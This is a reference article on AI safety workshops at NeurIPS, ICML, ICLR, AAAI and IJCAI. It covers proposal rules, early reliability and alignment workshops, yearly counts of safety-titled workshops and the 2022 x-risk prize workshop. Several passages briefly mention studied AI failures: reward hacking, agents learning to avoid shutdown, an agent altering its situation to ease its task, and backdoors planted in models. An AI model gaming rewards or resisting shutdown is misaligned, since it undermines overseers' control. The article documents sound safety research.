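# Safety workshops and tracks at machine learning and security conferences

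## What is a conference workshop, and which ones dealt with safety before 2022?

Safety workshops are research meetings where computer scientists present and discuss work on preventing AI systems from causing harm. They usually last one day and are held at larger conferences. The best-known hosts are the three big machine learning conferences: the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS, called NIPS until 2018), the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) and the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). Other safety workshops are held at general AI or computer security conferences. The number of safety workshops has grown quickly since 2022, and some conferences have also added categories for safety papers.

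Machine learning researchers publish mainly at conferences, while many other fields rely on journals. Reviewers judge the submissions, and the conference publishes the accepted papers in its proceedings. Universities and companies treat a paper at NeurIPS, ICML or ICLR as a mark of quality when they admit doctoral students, hire or promote, so young researchers have good reason to work on topics that these conferences accept papers on. A place on the programme also gives a marginal subject, as AI safety was in the mid-2010s, an audience that would not otherwise seek it out.

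The main conference consists of the papers that go through full review and appear in the proceedings. A track is a category of submissions within the conference that has its own reviewers or review criteria, but the conference's chairs still oversee it. A workshop is a separate event at the conference that a group of researchers proposes and runs, with its own call for papers. The organisers choose the theme, speakers and papers, so a workshop can take up a subject years before the main conference does.

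### From proposal to poster session

The rules for NeurIPS 2026, which takes place in December in Sydney, Paris and Atlanta, illustrate the sequence. Proposals were due on 6 June. *Guidance for NeurIPS Workshop Proposals 2026*, by the workshop chairs Zamzmi, Ricci and colleagues, limits proposals to three pages on the workshop and two on its organisers. The organisers must describe the topic, list the invited speakers and say which have agreed, and estimate attendance. If the workshop has run before, they must also report how many papers it received and accepted and how many people came.

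The chairs then appoint reviewers to assess each proposal in writing, and settle the list by consensus. They state that they do not simply add up scores. Space is a harder limit for workshops than for papers. Araujo, Dieng and colleagues point out in *Guidance for ICLR 2026 Workshop Proposals* that the number of rooms at the venue caps the number of workshops. Paris and Atlanta can each take 9 to 13 workshops a day. NeurIPS may accept two strong proposals on similar themes, while ICLR picks one. ICML's 2026 call for workshops warns that some proposals will be rejected even though they follow every guideline.

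Organisers whose proposals are accepted publish a call for papers. NeurIPS suggested 29 August 2026 as the submission deadline and required decisions by 29 September, leaving about a month for reviewing. The organisers recruit the reviewers themselves, and the chairs want each paper to get three reviews and no reviewer to have more than three papers. The papers are often short and unfinished. ICLR encourages a category of "tiny or short" papers, such as a test of one simple idea or a re-analysis of someone else's result. Araujo and colleagues present this category as a way for junior researchers and authors outside the usual conference circuit to take part.

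A workshop day lasts seven to nine hours. Invited speakers give talks, a few authors present their papers on stage, and the rest answer questions beside their posters. The NeurIPS chairs want much of the time to go to discussion and complain about proposals that list a dozen or more invited speakers.

Workshop papers are usually non-archival, which means that they do not count as formal publications and the same work may later appear in a conference or journal. At NeurIPS this holds for every workshop, but the chairs do not want workshops to show work that a machine learning conference has already published, including papers from that year's main conference. Authors risk little by submitting, since they get early comments and a poster and can still send the paper to the main conference afterwards. This also makes acceptance at a workshop weak evidence of a paper's quality, and the number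 of workshop papers mostly measures interest in a topic.

Workshop funding comes largely from outside the conference. ICML gives each workshop a room, basic audio equipment and five free registrations, but does not pay speakers' travel costs. Organisers or their sponsors pay for catering and anything else, and some have raised outside funds to bring speakers in. A foundation can therefore support a workshop on a subject it wants covered for a modest sum, but it cannot buy a place on the programme because the conference's chairs choose among the proposals.

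### Who gets to organise and speak

The NeurIPS chairs weigh the importance and freshness of the topic, the room for discussion, the diversity of organisers and speakers, the team's experience, and how the workshop differs from earlier ones. For 2026 they added a question, "Why now?", about what would go wrong if the workshop did not happen that year. ICML uses similar criteria. In its call, ICML warns that a workshop on "AI Safety" may interest many people but "will not likely distinguish your proposal from other proposals", and recommends a narrower title such as "Uncertainty Representation under Distribution Shifts".

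No safety workshop is guaranteed to return. ICML favours the first or second edition of a theme over a long-running series. NeurIPS and ICLR treat a series neutrally, but both expect some new organisers.

Conflict-of-interest rules further limit who can take part. At NeurIPS and ICLR, workshop chairs may not organise a workshop or give an invited talk at one, and proposal reviewers may not later accept an invitation to speak at a workshop they reviewed. Neither chairs nor reviewers may influence a decision on a proposal with an organiser from their own institution. At a large company, this rule covers all employees worldwide, so the ICLR 2026 chair who works at Google DeepMind had no say over proposals with colleagues among the organisers.

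Organisers of NeurIPS workshops may not give talks at their own events, though they may introduce the day or moderate a panel. *Guidance for NeurIPS Workshop Proposals 2023* (Lin, Lourentzou and colleagues) already had this rule, which keeps people from building an event around their own work. For 2026, NeurIPS also barred organisers and people with close ties to them, such as their doctoral students, from submitting papers to the workshop. It limited teams to eight members and each person to two proposals. *Guidance for NeurIPS Workshop Proposals 2025* (Gomez Rodriguez, Fung and Papamarkou) had none of these limits. The ban on submissions is a drawback in a small field, because a professor who organises a workshop on a specialised safety question now prevents their own group from submitting papers to it.

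### What the title words signal

"Safe" in a title usually refers to harm that a system causes without being attacked, and "secure" to harm that an attacker causes. Chen, Xie and colleagues made roughly this distinction in *Security and Safety in Machine Learning Systems*, a workshop at ICLR in 2021. They put worst-case attacks under security, and constraints such as that a self-driving car should not hit pedestrians under safety. "Trustworthy" tends to cover robustness, privacy, fairness and explainability together, while "responsible" is more about ethics and the conduct of the people who build and deploy the systems, but organisers use both terms loosely.

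A safety-titled workshop is one whose title contains a form of "safe", "secure", "trust" or "responsible". This definition makes counting possible but misses some of the most relevant early events.

### Reliability and alignment, 2016 and 2017

One of these was Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild, which met at ICML in New York on 23 June 2016. In the call for papers, Steinhardt (2016) asked how anyone can be confident that a system that worked well in the past will keep doing so when its inputs change or an adversary picks them. The themes were robustness, adaptation to new conditions, and monitoring by humans. Jacob Steinhardt and Percy Liang of Stanford organised it with Tom Dietterich of Oregon State University, Adrian Weller of Cambridge, and Andrew Critch and Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the risks of highly capable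 future AI. The organisers therefore included both established machine learning academics and people from a group then well outside the field's mainstream.

The workshop moved to NIPS in Barcelona that December, with Dylan Hadfield-Menell of Berkeley and David Duvenaud of Toronto replacing Dietterich, Critch and Taylor on the team. Steinhardt (2016), in a second *CfP*, listed five themes. One was value learning, which covers how a system can acquire a goal that captures what its users care about, and how it should act while unsure of that goal. The official programme page, NeurIPS's *Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild*, omits value learning and lists only the other four, which would have been familiar to machine learning researchers. There is no public explanation for the omission.

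The sponsors were the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making foundation, and two Cambridge centres, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), which studies threats to humanity's survival. The organisers had written of "reliability engineering for machine learning systems", while CSER's website described the same 29 papers as being "in AI safety". CSER credited such workshops with embedding safety in the wider field and giving safety researchers a place to publish.

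ICML hosted another edition of *Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild* in 2017, with more emphasis on the human factors around a deployed system. By the end of that year, part of the same team was openly using the vocabulary of alignment. Hadfield-Menell, Steinhardt, Duvenaud, David Krueger and Anca Dragan organized *Aligned Artificial Intelligence*, a workshop at NIPS on 9 December 2017. They observed that reinforcement learning agents, which learn by trial and error from a numerical reward, often "hack" the reward instead of doing what the designer meant. They named three challenges: learning complex rewards that reflect human preferences, engineering systems that stay reliable under unfamiliar or hostile inputs, and coping with the limited knowledge and rationality of both machines and users.

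The speakers came from different research areas. Ian Goodfellow's *Adversarial Robustness for Aligned AI* covered adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly so that a model misclassifies them. Jan Leike's *Learning Reward Functions* (2017) covered the core alignment problem. The Future of Life Institute's *Deep Safety* (2017), a participant's report from the conference, describes near-term safety as already mainstream and long-term safety as "slowly going mainstream". This is one person's impression, published on the site of an organisation that campaigns on the subject.

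### Safe Machine Learning at ICLR, 2019

ICLR held its first workshops on particular topics in 2019, including Safe Machine Learning in New Orleans on 6 May. Four of its eight organisers worked at DeepMind (Silvia Chiappa, Victoria Krakovna, Jonathan Uesato and Ray Jiang); the others were Adrià Garriga-Alonso and Adrian Weller of Cambridge, Andrew Trask of Oxford and Christina Heinze-Deml of ETH Zürich. They divided the subject into specification (defining the system's purpose), robustness (withstanding disturbances) and assurance (monitoring and controlling the system). These categories included fairness and privacy as well as reward hacking and agents that learn to avoid being switched off. One aim on the official page, ICLR's *Safe Machine Learning*, was to bring together researchers on near-term safety, which concerns the failures of present systems, and long-term safety, which concerns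 more capable future systems.

Authors submitted extended abstracts of up to four pages to the SafeML workshop under their own names, and they could submit the same work elsewhere at the same time, according to *SafeML2019*, the workshop's page on the submission system EasyChair. The organisers published no formal proceedings. About 100 people attended.

In *ICLR Safe ML Workshop Report*, Krakovna (2019) reported that five of the 35 accepted papers dealt with long-term safety or value alignment. Fourteen were on adversarial examples, five on interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a model), and the remaining eleven on safe reinforcement learning, other kinds of robustness, fairness, verification and privacy. The skew came from the submissions, since the call was broad but half of the near-term submissions were on adversarial examples, already a flourishing research area.

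In one of the long-term papers, Krueger and colleagues showed in experiments that a learning agent can have an incentive to change the situations it faces so that its task gets easier. Krakovna gives the example of a household robot that must predict whether its owner will want coffee, and wakes the owner early to make the prediction easy. In another long-term paper, Jack Clark and Gillian Hadfield proposed a market of private regulators under government oversight.

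The panels discussed whether the two groups had a common problem. One argument that they did was that an agent gaming its reward has in effect found an adversarial example for the reward function, so work on robustness could also help alignment. But participants cautioned that similar problems do not necessarily have transferable solutions, because a fix for a present-day failure may not be general enough for value alignment. The same caution applies to any later claim that a workshop full of near-term papers advances long-term safety.

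### SafeAI and AISafety at the general AI conferences

Separate safety workshops began in the same year at two older conferences that cover all of artificial intelligence, the conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) and the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI). AAAI had already hosted the *3rd International Workshop on AI, Ethics and Society* in 2017, after editions in 2015 and 2016.

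SafeAI met at AAAI in Honolulu on 27 January 2019. Its organisers were Huáscar Espinoza of the French research institute CEA LIST, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge, Xiaowei Huang of Liverpool, José Hernández-Orallo of Valencia and Mauricio Castillo-Effen of the aerospace company Lockheed Martin. They took a safety engineering approach, and EasyChair's *SafeAI 2019* lists certification, standards, liability and runtime monitoring among the workshop's topics. It also lists reward hacking and the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems with abilities as broad as a human's.

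CSER, which co-organised the workshop through Ó hÉigeartaigh, reported 22 papers, several of them on automated driving. An IBM team won the best-paper prize for a method of detecting backdoors, hidden triggers that an attacker plants in a model through its training data. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Hernández-Orallo themselves co-wrote a shortlisted paper, which the 2026 NeurIPS rules would not allow.

AISafety, the sister event at IJCAI, followed in Macao on 11 and 12 August 2019. Espinoza, Huang, Hernández-Orallo and Ó hÉigeartaigh organised it with Han Yu, Cynthia Chen, Freddy Lecue of the defence company Thales and Richard Mallah of the Future of Life Institute. Its scope, as stated in EasyChair's *AISafety 2019*, ran from present-day systems "up to and including" AGI. The first day was for papers, and the second was for the AI Safety Landscape, an effort to map the field through invited talks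 and panels.

Both series departed from the non-archival custom by publishing proceedings through CEUR-WS, a free online series for workshop papers, beginning with *Proceedings of the AAAI Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety 2019* (Espinoza, Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues, 2019). For the 2022 edition, SafeAI's organisers explained that the series was "archival" only in that papers could not be removed later, compared it to a preprint server, and let authors opt out. Two or three reviewers read each submission and could see the authors' names. In 2020 the organisers of both workshops also welcomed papers that the host conference had rejected, and offered to look at the earlier reviews. The workshops gave researchers a way to publish citable safety papers with a lower threshold for acceptance than the main conference.

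These workshops also continued for several years. dblp's *AISafety@IJCAI 2021* lists a third year of proceedings at IJCAI, and *Proceedings of the Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety 2022*, edited by Pedroza, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues (2022), covers a SafeAI meeting held online that February. At the machine learning conferences, the early events were held irregularly and under changing names.

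A search by title finds SafeAI, AISafety, Safe Machine Learning, the 2021 ICLR workshop on security and safety, and a workshop on dependable and secure machine learning that AAAI hosted the day after the first SafeAI. It misses Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild, Aligned Artificial Intelligence, and the 2019 ICML workshop on uncertainty and robustness in deep learning, which covered largely the same questions about unfamiliar inputs that Safe Machine Learning had covered under robustness a month earlier. Some of the growth in safety titles after 2022 could therefore come from renaming subjects that already had a workshop.

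## How much did the number of safety-titled workshops grow?

NeurIPS hosted four safety-titled workshops in 2022 and has announced ten for December 2026. Its workshop programme grew from 63 events to 102 over the same years, so the share with safety titles rose much less, from about 7% to about 10%. That share fell twice in between. ICLR's share was no higher in 2025 than in 2022. ICML listed six safety-titled workshops among 43 in 2026, the largest share in the table below.

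The totals come from the conferences' own announcements and programmes. The counts of safety titles are this reference's own. A workshop counts if its title or subtitle contains "safe", "secure", "trust" or "responsible", or a word built on one of them, such as "security" or "trustworthy".

| Conference | Year | Proposals | Workshops | Acceptance rate | Safety-titled | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
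| NeurIPS | 2022 | 106 | 63 | 59% | 4 of 59 | 7% |
| | 2023 | 167 | 58 | 35% | 2 of 58 | 3% |
| | 2024 | 204 | 56 | 27% | 6 of 56 | 11% |
| | 2025 | – | 63 | – | 4 of 63 | 6% |
| | 2026 (announced) | 454 | 102 | 22% | 10 of 102 | 10% |
| ICML | 2025 | about 150 | – | – | – | – |
| | 2026 | 247 | 44 | 18% | 6 of 43 | 14% |
| ICLR | 2022 | 45 | 19 | 42% | 1 of 19 | 5% |
| | 2023 | 51 | 26 | 51% | 3 of 26 | 12% |
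| | 2024 | 103 | 20 | 19% | 2 of 20 | 10% |
| | 2025 | 122 | 40 | 33% | 2 of 40 | 5% |
| | 2026 | 135 | 40 | 30% | – | – |

The share is a fraction of the titles on the published list, which sometimes omits accepted workshops. *Announcing the NeurIPS 2022 Workshops* (Sedghi, Lin and colleagues, 2022) reports 63 accepted workshops but lists 60, one of them marked as cancelled. The true share for 2022 lies between 6% and 13%, depending on the four missing titles. The 2026 proposal figures for NeurIPS and ICLR exclude invalid submissions. Including them would raise the figures to 477 and 151.

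### Proposals grew faster than rooms

NeurIPS received 106 workshop proposals in 2022, slightly fewer than the year before, then 167 in 2023 (Lin, Lourentzou and colleagues, 2023, *Announcing the NeurIPS 2023 Workshops*) and 204 in 2024 (Salim, Han and colleagues, 2024, *Announcing the NeurIPS 2024 Workshops*). The number of accepted workshops fell from 63 in 2022 to 56 in 2024, partly because the 2022 total included 15 virtual workshops and the conference returned to in-person events in 2023. Over the same two years, the acceptance rate fell from 59% to 27%.

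NeurIPS gained workshop space by adding cities. In 2025 it held workshops in San Diego and Mexico City, and for 2026 it has announced 48 in Sydney, 28 in Paris and 26 in Atlanta, between 11 and 13 December (NeurIPS, 2026). Valid proposals have more than quadrupled since 2022, so the acceptance rate still fell, to 22%.

ICLR's rates depend even more on the venue. ICLR received 45 proposals for its 2022 conference, which was held wholly online (Behbahani and Marivate, *Announcing the Accepted Workshops at ICLR 2022*), and 51 for 2023 (Walcott-Bryant, Cintas and colleagues, *Announcing the Accepted Workshops at ICLR 2023*). The number doubled to 103 for 2024, but the rooms in Vienna allowed only 20 workshops, all on one day (Walcott-Bryant, Tadesse and colleagues, *Announcing the Accepted Workshops at ICLR 2024*). The 2025 conference in Singapore had two workshop days. It accepted 40 of 122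 proposals (Sui, Alquier and colleagues, *Workshops at ICLR 2025*), so the acceptance rate rose from 19% to 33% even though there were more proposals. ICLR again accepted 40 for 2026, from 135 valid proposals.

Competition was toughest at ICML. Neu and Paquette (2026) report in *Announcing the ICML 2026 Workshops and Affinity Workshops* that the conference received 247 proposals, up from about 150 the year before, and had space for 44.

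These counts don't show how safety proposals fared against others, because the conferences publish the titles of accepted workshops but not rejected ones. A change in the share of accepted workshops could reflect a change in what people proposed or in what the chairs chose.

The chairs also deliberately balance topics, which probably holds down the share of any subject that becomes popular. Salim and colleagues write that they could not accept all of the many strong proposals on large language models in 2024. At ICML in 2026, Neu and Paquette first cut the list to about 70 proposals, then grouped those by topic and compared them within each group. At least 60 of the original proposals had some version of "agentic AI" in the title, and only a handful of those got in. If safety proposals multiplied in the same way, most of the increase would not appear in a count of accepted workshops, so safety's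 share could stay level while interest grew.

ICML's 14% needs particular caution because the chairs, Neu and Paquette, chose the programme without outside reviewers and admit that some decisions reflected "our personal taste as scientists". NeurIPS, by contrast, recruited 353 reviewers for its 2026 proposals. ICML's list has 43 titles, so two more or two fewer safety titles would have moved the share by almost five percentage points.

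### The counting rule on the NeurIPS lists of 2024 and 2026

The 2024 list has six matches:

- Safe Generative AI
- Towards Safe & Trustworthy Agents
- Socially Responsible Language Modelling Research
- Responsibly Building Next Generation of Multimodal Foundation Models
- GenAI for Health: Potential, Trust and Policy Compliance
- Advancements In Medical Foundation Models: Explainability, Robustness, Security, and Beyond

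All six plausibly concern the safety or trustworthiness of AI systems, although in the two medical workshops the matching word is one item in a subtitle.

The rule leaves out at least three workshops from the same year that a safety researcher would probably want to count. One was on red teaming, or deliberately attacking a system to find its flaws. Another, New Frontiers in Adversarial Machine Learning, was on the attacks that had dominated ICLR's safety workshop in 2019. The third, Pluralistic Alignment, was on fitting AI systems to people whose values differ. For 2023, the rule leaves out Backdoors in Deep Learning and the workshop on backdoor attacks and defences that ICLR hosted that spring. It does count a health workshop with "Trust" in its subtitle.

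For 2026 the matches in Sydney are:

- Trustworthy AI Evaluation
- The Third Workshop on Agents in the Wild: Safety, Security, and Beyond
- Responsible Communication of Machine Learning Research in Biomedicine
- The Third Workshop on GenAI for Health Agentic Systems, Clinical Trust, and Future Potential
- XAI4Science: Knowledge Discovery and Trust through Interpretable Foundation Models

Paris has workshops titled "Foundations of Language Model Security" and "Trustworthy AI for Good". Atlanta has a workshop on secure and trustworthy quantum machine learning, one on child safety, and "Can We Trust the Judge? Building Reliable Evaluation for Language Models".

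That last title is a false match. Researchers often use one language model to grade another's answers, and the workshop is about how reliable those grades are, which is a measurement question. The biomedical workshop is also doubtful, because its title refers to how researchers communicate results, not how an AI system behaves. "Trustworthy AI Evaluation" can mean the evaluation of trustworthy AI or an evaluation that people can trust. Excluding the judge and biomedical workshops leaves eight for 2026, and excluding all three leaves seven. The share is then 7% or 8%, below the 11% of 2024, a year in which no match looks clearly wrong.

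The XAI4Science (explainable AI for science) workshop series entered the count without changing its subject much. When ICLR hosted the workshop in 2025, its subtitle was "From Understanding Model Behavior to Discovering New Scientific Knowledge", which did not qualify as safety-titled. The 2026 subtitle still refers to discovering knowledge through interpretable models but adds "Trust", so the workshop now counts.

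The 2025 count also required some judgement. NeurIPS (2025) lists 29 workshops for the Saturday in San Diego, 26 for the Sunday and eight in Mexico City. Four titles match. Two were in Mexico City, on safe robotic systems and on socially responsible and trustworthy foundation models (large models that developers adapt to many uses). The two in San Diego, both on the Saturday, were the returning health workshop and "Biosecurity Safeguards for Generative AI", which counts only because the search matched parts of its first two words. The count excludes a Saturday workshop on preventing unauthorised copying and modification of language models, though its subject was plainly security.

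Some ICML workshops also covered safety-related subjects without having a safety title. None of the 17 workshops on the Friday of the 2025 conference had one, but one workshop dealt with models of human feedback for AI alignment. Another, whose organisers wanted to bring together experts in AI safety, privacy and policy, dealt with removing sensitive data and harmful knowledge from trained models.

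The table gives no earlier shares for ICML, but the conference had at least one safety-titled workshop before then. Amazon Science's *ICML 2024* (2024) lists NextGenAISafety on 26 July of that year. ICML (2025) hosted a workshop on memorisation in foundation models, which returned in 2026 with "Trustworthy" in its title.

### A wider word list

A broader count adds six terms to the original four: forms of "adversary", "backdoor", "red teaming", "robust", "reliable" and "align". The first three cover the attack workshops that the original rule leaves out. "Reliable" and "align" would have matched the workshops Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild and Aligned Artificial Intelligence, and "robust" covers one of the oldest themes of safety workshops.

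| Conference and year | Four words | Wider list |
|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2022 | 4 (7%) | 5 (8%) |
| NeurIPS 2023 | 2 (3%) | 4 (7%) |
| NeurIPS 2024 | 6 (11%) | 9 (16%) |
| NeurIPS 2025 | 4 (6%) | 6 (10%) |
| NeurIPS 2026 (announced) | 10 (10%) | 16 (16%) |
| ICML 2026 | 6 (14%) | 7 (16%) |
| ICLR 2022 | 1 (5%) | 2 (11%) |
| ICLR 2023 | 3 (12%) | 4 (15%) |
| ICLR 2024 | 2 (10%) | 3 (15%) |
| ICLR 2025 | 2 (5%) | 5 (13%) |

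The levels rise, but with both lists the NeurIPS figure dips in 2023, peaks in 2024, dips again in 2025 and returns to its 2024 level in 2026. The choice of words therefore probably does not explain this pattern.

The wider list also has errors, since it counts three workshops that aren't about safety. One, in 2025, was about "aligning" reinforcement learning theorists and experimentalists, meaning getting them to cooperate. The other two, both at ICLR, were on representational alignment, a field that compares how different systems, such as brains and neural networks, represent the same things. Without these three, the wider count falls to five for NeurIPS in 2025, two for ICLR in 2024 and four for ICLR in 2025.

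The word "reliable" in a title is also a weaker sign that a workshop is about safety than it was in 2016. Three of the six titles that the wider list adds for 2026 were included because they contain this word, and one of them is about simulating clinical trials.

The count still misses some relevant workshops. ICML's 2026 programme includes Technical AI Governance Research and Mechanistic Interpretability, and NeurIPS that year has two workshops on privacy and one called Interpretability as a Science. Adding "privacy", "interpretable" and "governance" would catch them, but the count would then cover the whole range of concerns about how AI systems behave and who controls them, more than safety in particular.

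### Which of the words became more common

The four words did not all become more common at the same time. NeurIPS had one workshop with a form of "safe" in its title in 2022, none in 2023, and two each year from 2024 to 2026. Two workshops were almost 4% of the 2024 programme but only 2% of the larger 2026 one.

Most of the growth came from titles containing a form of "trust", which rose from two of six matches in 2024 to six of ten in 2026. "Trust" is also the loosest of the four terms, and two of the six "trust" titles in 2026 are the judge workshop and the ambiguous one on evaluation. The count for "safe", which stayed flat, is a better guide than the rising total to whether workshops on preventing AI systems from causing harm became more common.

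ICLR listed 105 workshops from 2022 to 2025, and none has "safe" in its title, although the conference hosted a workshop called Safe Machine Learning in 2019. The eight workshops counted as matches since 2022 all use "trust", "secure" or "responsible".

ICML's warning that a workshop on "AI Safety" would not stand out may explain part of this. The six safety-titled workshops that ICML accepted all pair the word with a narrower topic, such as memorisation, long videos, compositional learning (building complex abilities from simpler ones) or agents. If proposers took the advice, some replaced "safety" with a more specific term, so the count excludes their workshops.

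### Did the share rise after 2023?

NeurIPS had two safety-titled workshops in 2023 and six in 2024, so their share appeared to triple. With counts this small, one workshop more or less changes the NeurIPS share by one to two percentage points, and it changed ICLR's 2024 share by five. The small counts and the 2025 figure are both reasons to doubt that the NeurIPS share tripled and then levelled off at around 10%, as the yearly figures alone suggest.

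Pooling the years gives a steadier comparison. NeurIPS listed 117 workshops in 2022 and 2023, and six of them (5%) had safety titles. In 2024 to 2026, 20 of 221 (9%) did. If the underlying frequency had not changed, a gap this large would appear by chance about one time in five, according to a standard test for comparing two proportions. With the wider list, the shares are 8% and 14%, a gap that would appear by chance about one time in twelve. A moderate rise at NeurIPS is therefore likely but not certain.

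Safety-titled workshops did not grow as a share of ICLR workshops. They made up 9% in 2022 and 2023 together (four of 45) and 7% in 2024 and 2025 together (four of 60). With the wider list, the share was 13% in both periods.

Safety-titled workshops made up 6% of the two conferences' combined workshops in 2022, 6% in 2023, 11% in 2024 and 6% in 2025, so 2024 looks like one unusual year rather than the start of a lasting increase. The best evidence against that reading is NeurIPS's 2026 list, where the share is almost back to the 2024 figure on a much larger programme, but three of the list's ten matches are doubtful.

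### How much of the growth is growth of the conferences

NeurIPS has announced ten safety-titled workshops, six more than in 2022, in a programme of 102. At the 2022 share, a programme of that size would contain about seven, so about three of the six additional workshops come from the larger programme and three from a higher share. Without the judge and biomedical workshops, the increase is four, of which three come from the larger programme.

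The larger programme explains less than a fifth of the increase since 2023, when there were only two safety-titled workshops, but all of the increase since 2024. If safety-titled workshops had kept their 2024 share, there would be eleven among the 102 workshops, one more than the actual number. The wider list gives the same result since 2024, with about 16 expected and 16 announced.

The rise from two to ten is weak evidence of a surge in safety research because it uses the lowest year as the baseline. The rise from six to ten over the last two years reflects the move to three cities. Researchers still benefit, since they can choose from ten days on these subjects instead of six and have more places to present a paper, but the three cities overlap in time, so nobody can attend them all.

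The total across conferences also overstates the variety of events. ICML and NeurIPS together list 16 safety-titled workshops for 2026, but two names appear on both lists. The second workshop on Agents in the Wild was at ICML in July, and NeurIPS has announced the third for December. Trustworthy AI for Good is also on both programmes. That leaves 14 different names, including the workshop about AI judges.

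## What did the 2022 NeurIPS workshop on machine learning safety do differently?

The Workshop on Machine Learning Safety, held online at NeurIPS on 9 December 2022, offered authors prizes for discussing existential risk from AI ("x-risk"), the risk of human extinction or a permanent loss of control. Half of the $100,000 in prize money was for the best papers, and half was for papers with an x-risk analysis, a passage explaining how the work bears on existential risk. Earlier safety workshops had welcomed papers on long-term dangers but received few. The x-risk prizes were also open to authors who worked on other topics, if they could explain the connection.

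The official NeurIPS programme page, *Workshop on Machine Learning Safety*, lists the organisers as Dan Hendrycks, Victoria Krakovna, Dawn Song, Jacob Steinhardt and Nicholas Carlini. Krakovna had co-organised Safe Machine Learning at ICLR in 2019, and Steinhardt had co-organised the reliability and alignment workshops of 2016 and 2017. Hendrycks had recently finished a doctorate at Berkeley under Song and Steinhardt and was directing the Center for AI Safety, as Hendrycks writes in *ML Safety*. The center, a non-profit, gave the prizes.

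### Four areas of safety research

Three of the organisers had set out the workshop's scope a year earlier in a paper with John Schulman of OpenAI. Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021), in *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, named four areas that were ready for research:

- Robustness: making systems reliable when they face adversaries or highly unusual situations
- Monitoring: detecting anomalies, malicious use and unexpected functions inside a model
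- Alignment: building models that represent human values, which are hard to specify, and pursue them safely
- Systemic safety: using machine learning against wider risks in how people handle AI systems, such as cyberattacks or poor decisions by officials

Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, connected these areas to a formula from general risk analysis:

Risk = Hazard × Exposure × Vulnerability

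The multiplication signs only mean that the factors interact. The owners of a chemical plant can reduce risk by using less dangerous substances (hazard), building far from towns (exposure) or giving workers protective clothing (vulnerability). In AI, alignment makes the model less hazardous, monitoring reduces exposure, robustness reduces vulnerability, and systemic safety affects all three. Under this scheme, a researcher who works on image classifiers can claim to help reduce existential risk without studying advanced AI.

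The organisers described the workshop differently to different readers. Their summary on the NeurIPS page refers to "long-term and long-tail safety risks" but does not mention existential risk. They also announced the workshop in *NeurIPS ML Safety Workshop 2022*, a post on LessWrong, a forum where many readers worry about advanced AI, and mentioned existential risk in the opening lines. There they explained that interpretability belongs under monitoring because it could help people understand the goals of advanced systems, and they added corrigibility, a system's readiness to accept correction, to the description of alignment.

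In the same announcement, the organisers wrote that, to their knowledge, theirs was the first workshop at a top machine learning conference "to emphasize and explicitly discuss x-risks". The claim is plausible but narrow. The workshops Aligned Artificial Intelligence and Safe Machine Learning had already covered alignment or long-term safety at NeurIPS and ICLR, and SafeAI and AISafety had done so at general AI conferences. The 2022 organisers went further by naming existential risk as a subject and setting aside money for papers that discussed it.

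### What authors had to write

The ML Safety Newsletter gave 30 September as the deadline and said the second $50,000 would reward papers for how they relate to reducing "catastrophic or existential risks from AI". The LessWrong announcement was stricter. It required authors to explain adequately how their work relates to existential risk, and to engage with existing arguments for that risk or with strategies to reduce it. A closing sentence about the importance of safety would not have been enough, but the organisers did not define "adequately".

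The terms also left it unclear whether an author who engaged with the arguments and found them weak could win. Another prize in the same newsletter was more open to disagreement. The philanthropic FTX Future Fund offered $15,000 to $1.5 million for work that informed its assumptions about the future of AI, and wanted outsiders to scrutinise those assumptions.

Hendrycks and Mazeika had published a template for such an analysis, the "x-risk sheet", in June 2022. It has 15 questions, seven with written answers and eight with boxes to tick. The first eight questions concern how the paper could affect advanced AI. Authors explain how the work could reduce x-risk, then list the hazards it affects directly and the contributing factors it affects indirectly, such as the cost of safety features or an organisation's safety culture. They also describe a future scenario in which the research could prevent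 "the sudden, large-scale loss of life", or at least be highly beneficial.

The four boxes in this part are for possible weaknesses:

- The results are fragile, for example because the authors did not test the method on leading models.
- No practical system is likely to do the task much better than humans.
- The method depends heavily on human reliability or expert supervision.
- The method costs so much in performance or economic value that competitive pressure could discourage developers from using it.

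Six more questions ask whether the work improves safety more than it improves general capabilities, such as reasoning, planning or accuracy on ordinary tasks. One of them requires authors to name a way the paper could hasten general capabilities or x-risk. The last question lets authors clarify anything else. Hendrycks and Mazeika caution that no single answer settles whether a paper is relevant to x-risk.

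The second group of questions comes from their view that more capable models are not necessarily safer. A capable model may make fewer mistakes, but it can also do more damage if someone misuses it or it pursues the wrong goal. They therefore recommend measuring both the safety goal and general ability for each method, with general ability measured by, for example, accuracy on the image-recognition test ImageNet. If both scores rise, the method may have made the model no safer than ordinary progress would have.

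This standard excludes some work that researchers often present as alignment. Hendrycks and Mazeika argue that training a language model on users' preferences can simply make it more capable, because users prefer smarter models. They also treat truthfulness as a combination of accuracy, honesty and calibration (confidence that matches how often the model is right). Since accuracy is a general capability, they advise safety researchers to work on honesty and calibration.

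They also answer the objection that researchers need more capable models to study some long-term problems. They reply that many neglected problems do not require better models, and that safety researchers can use the capabilities others develop. Relying on others' models works only if the developers of the most capable ones give safety researchers enough access to them.

### The sample analyses

Hendrycks and Mazeika filled in sheets for five existing papers. One was the 2018 paper by Aleksander Mądry and colleagues on making neural networks robust to small changes in their inputs through adversarial training, in which a model learns from inputs altered to make it fail. The sheet presents the method as a defence against a future AI system that finds and exploits flaws in its objective, much as an attacker does with a classifier. Hendrycks and Mazeika concede that the paper's distance measures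 may not suit such objectives. They also tick the box for competitive pressure, because the method lowers ordinary accuracy and requires more computation for training.

Hendrycks and Mazeika admit that Jiminy Cricket, a set of 25 text adventure games with labels for immoral actions, offers few opportunities to seek power. They also disclose that the project modified a software library to make a language model generate text faster, which helps general capabilities, but they leave the corresponding box empty because the change was minor and similar tools existed. Both co-wrote the Jiminy Cricket paper, so in this case they were judging their own work.

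For a paper on anomaly detection, again partly their own, they mention that better detectors could strengthen totalitarian regimes but judge the benefits to be greater.

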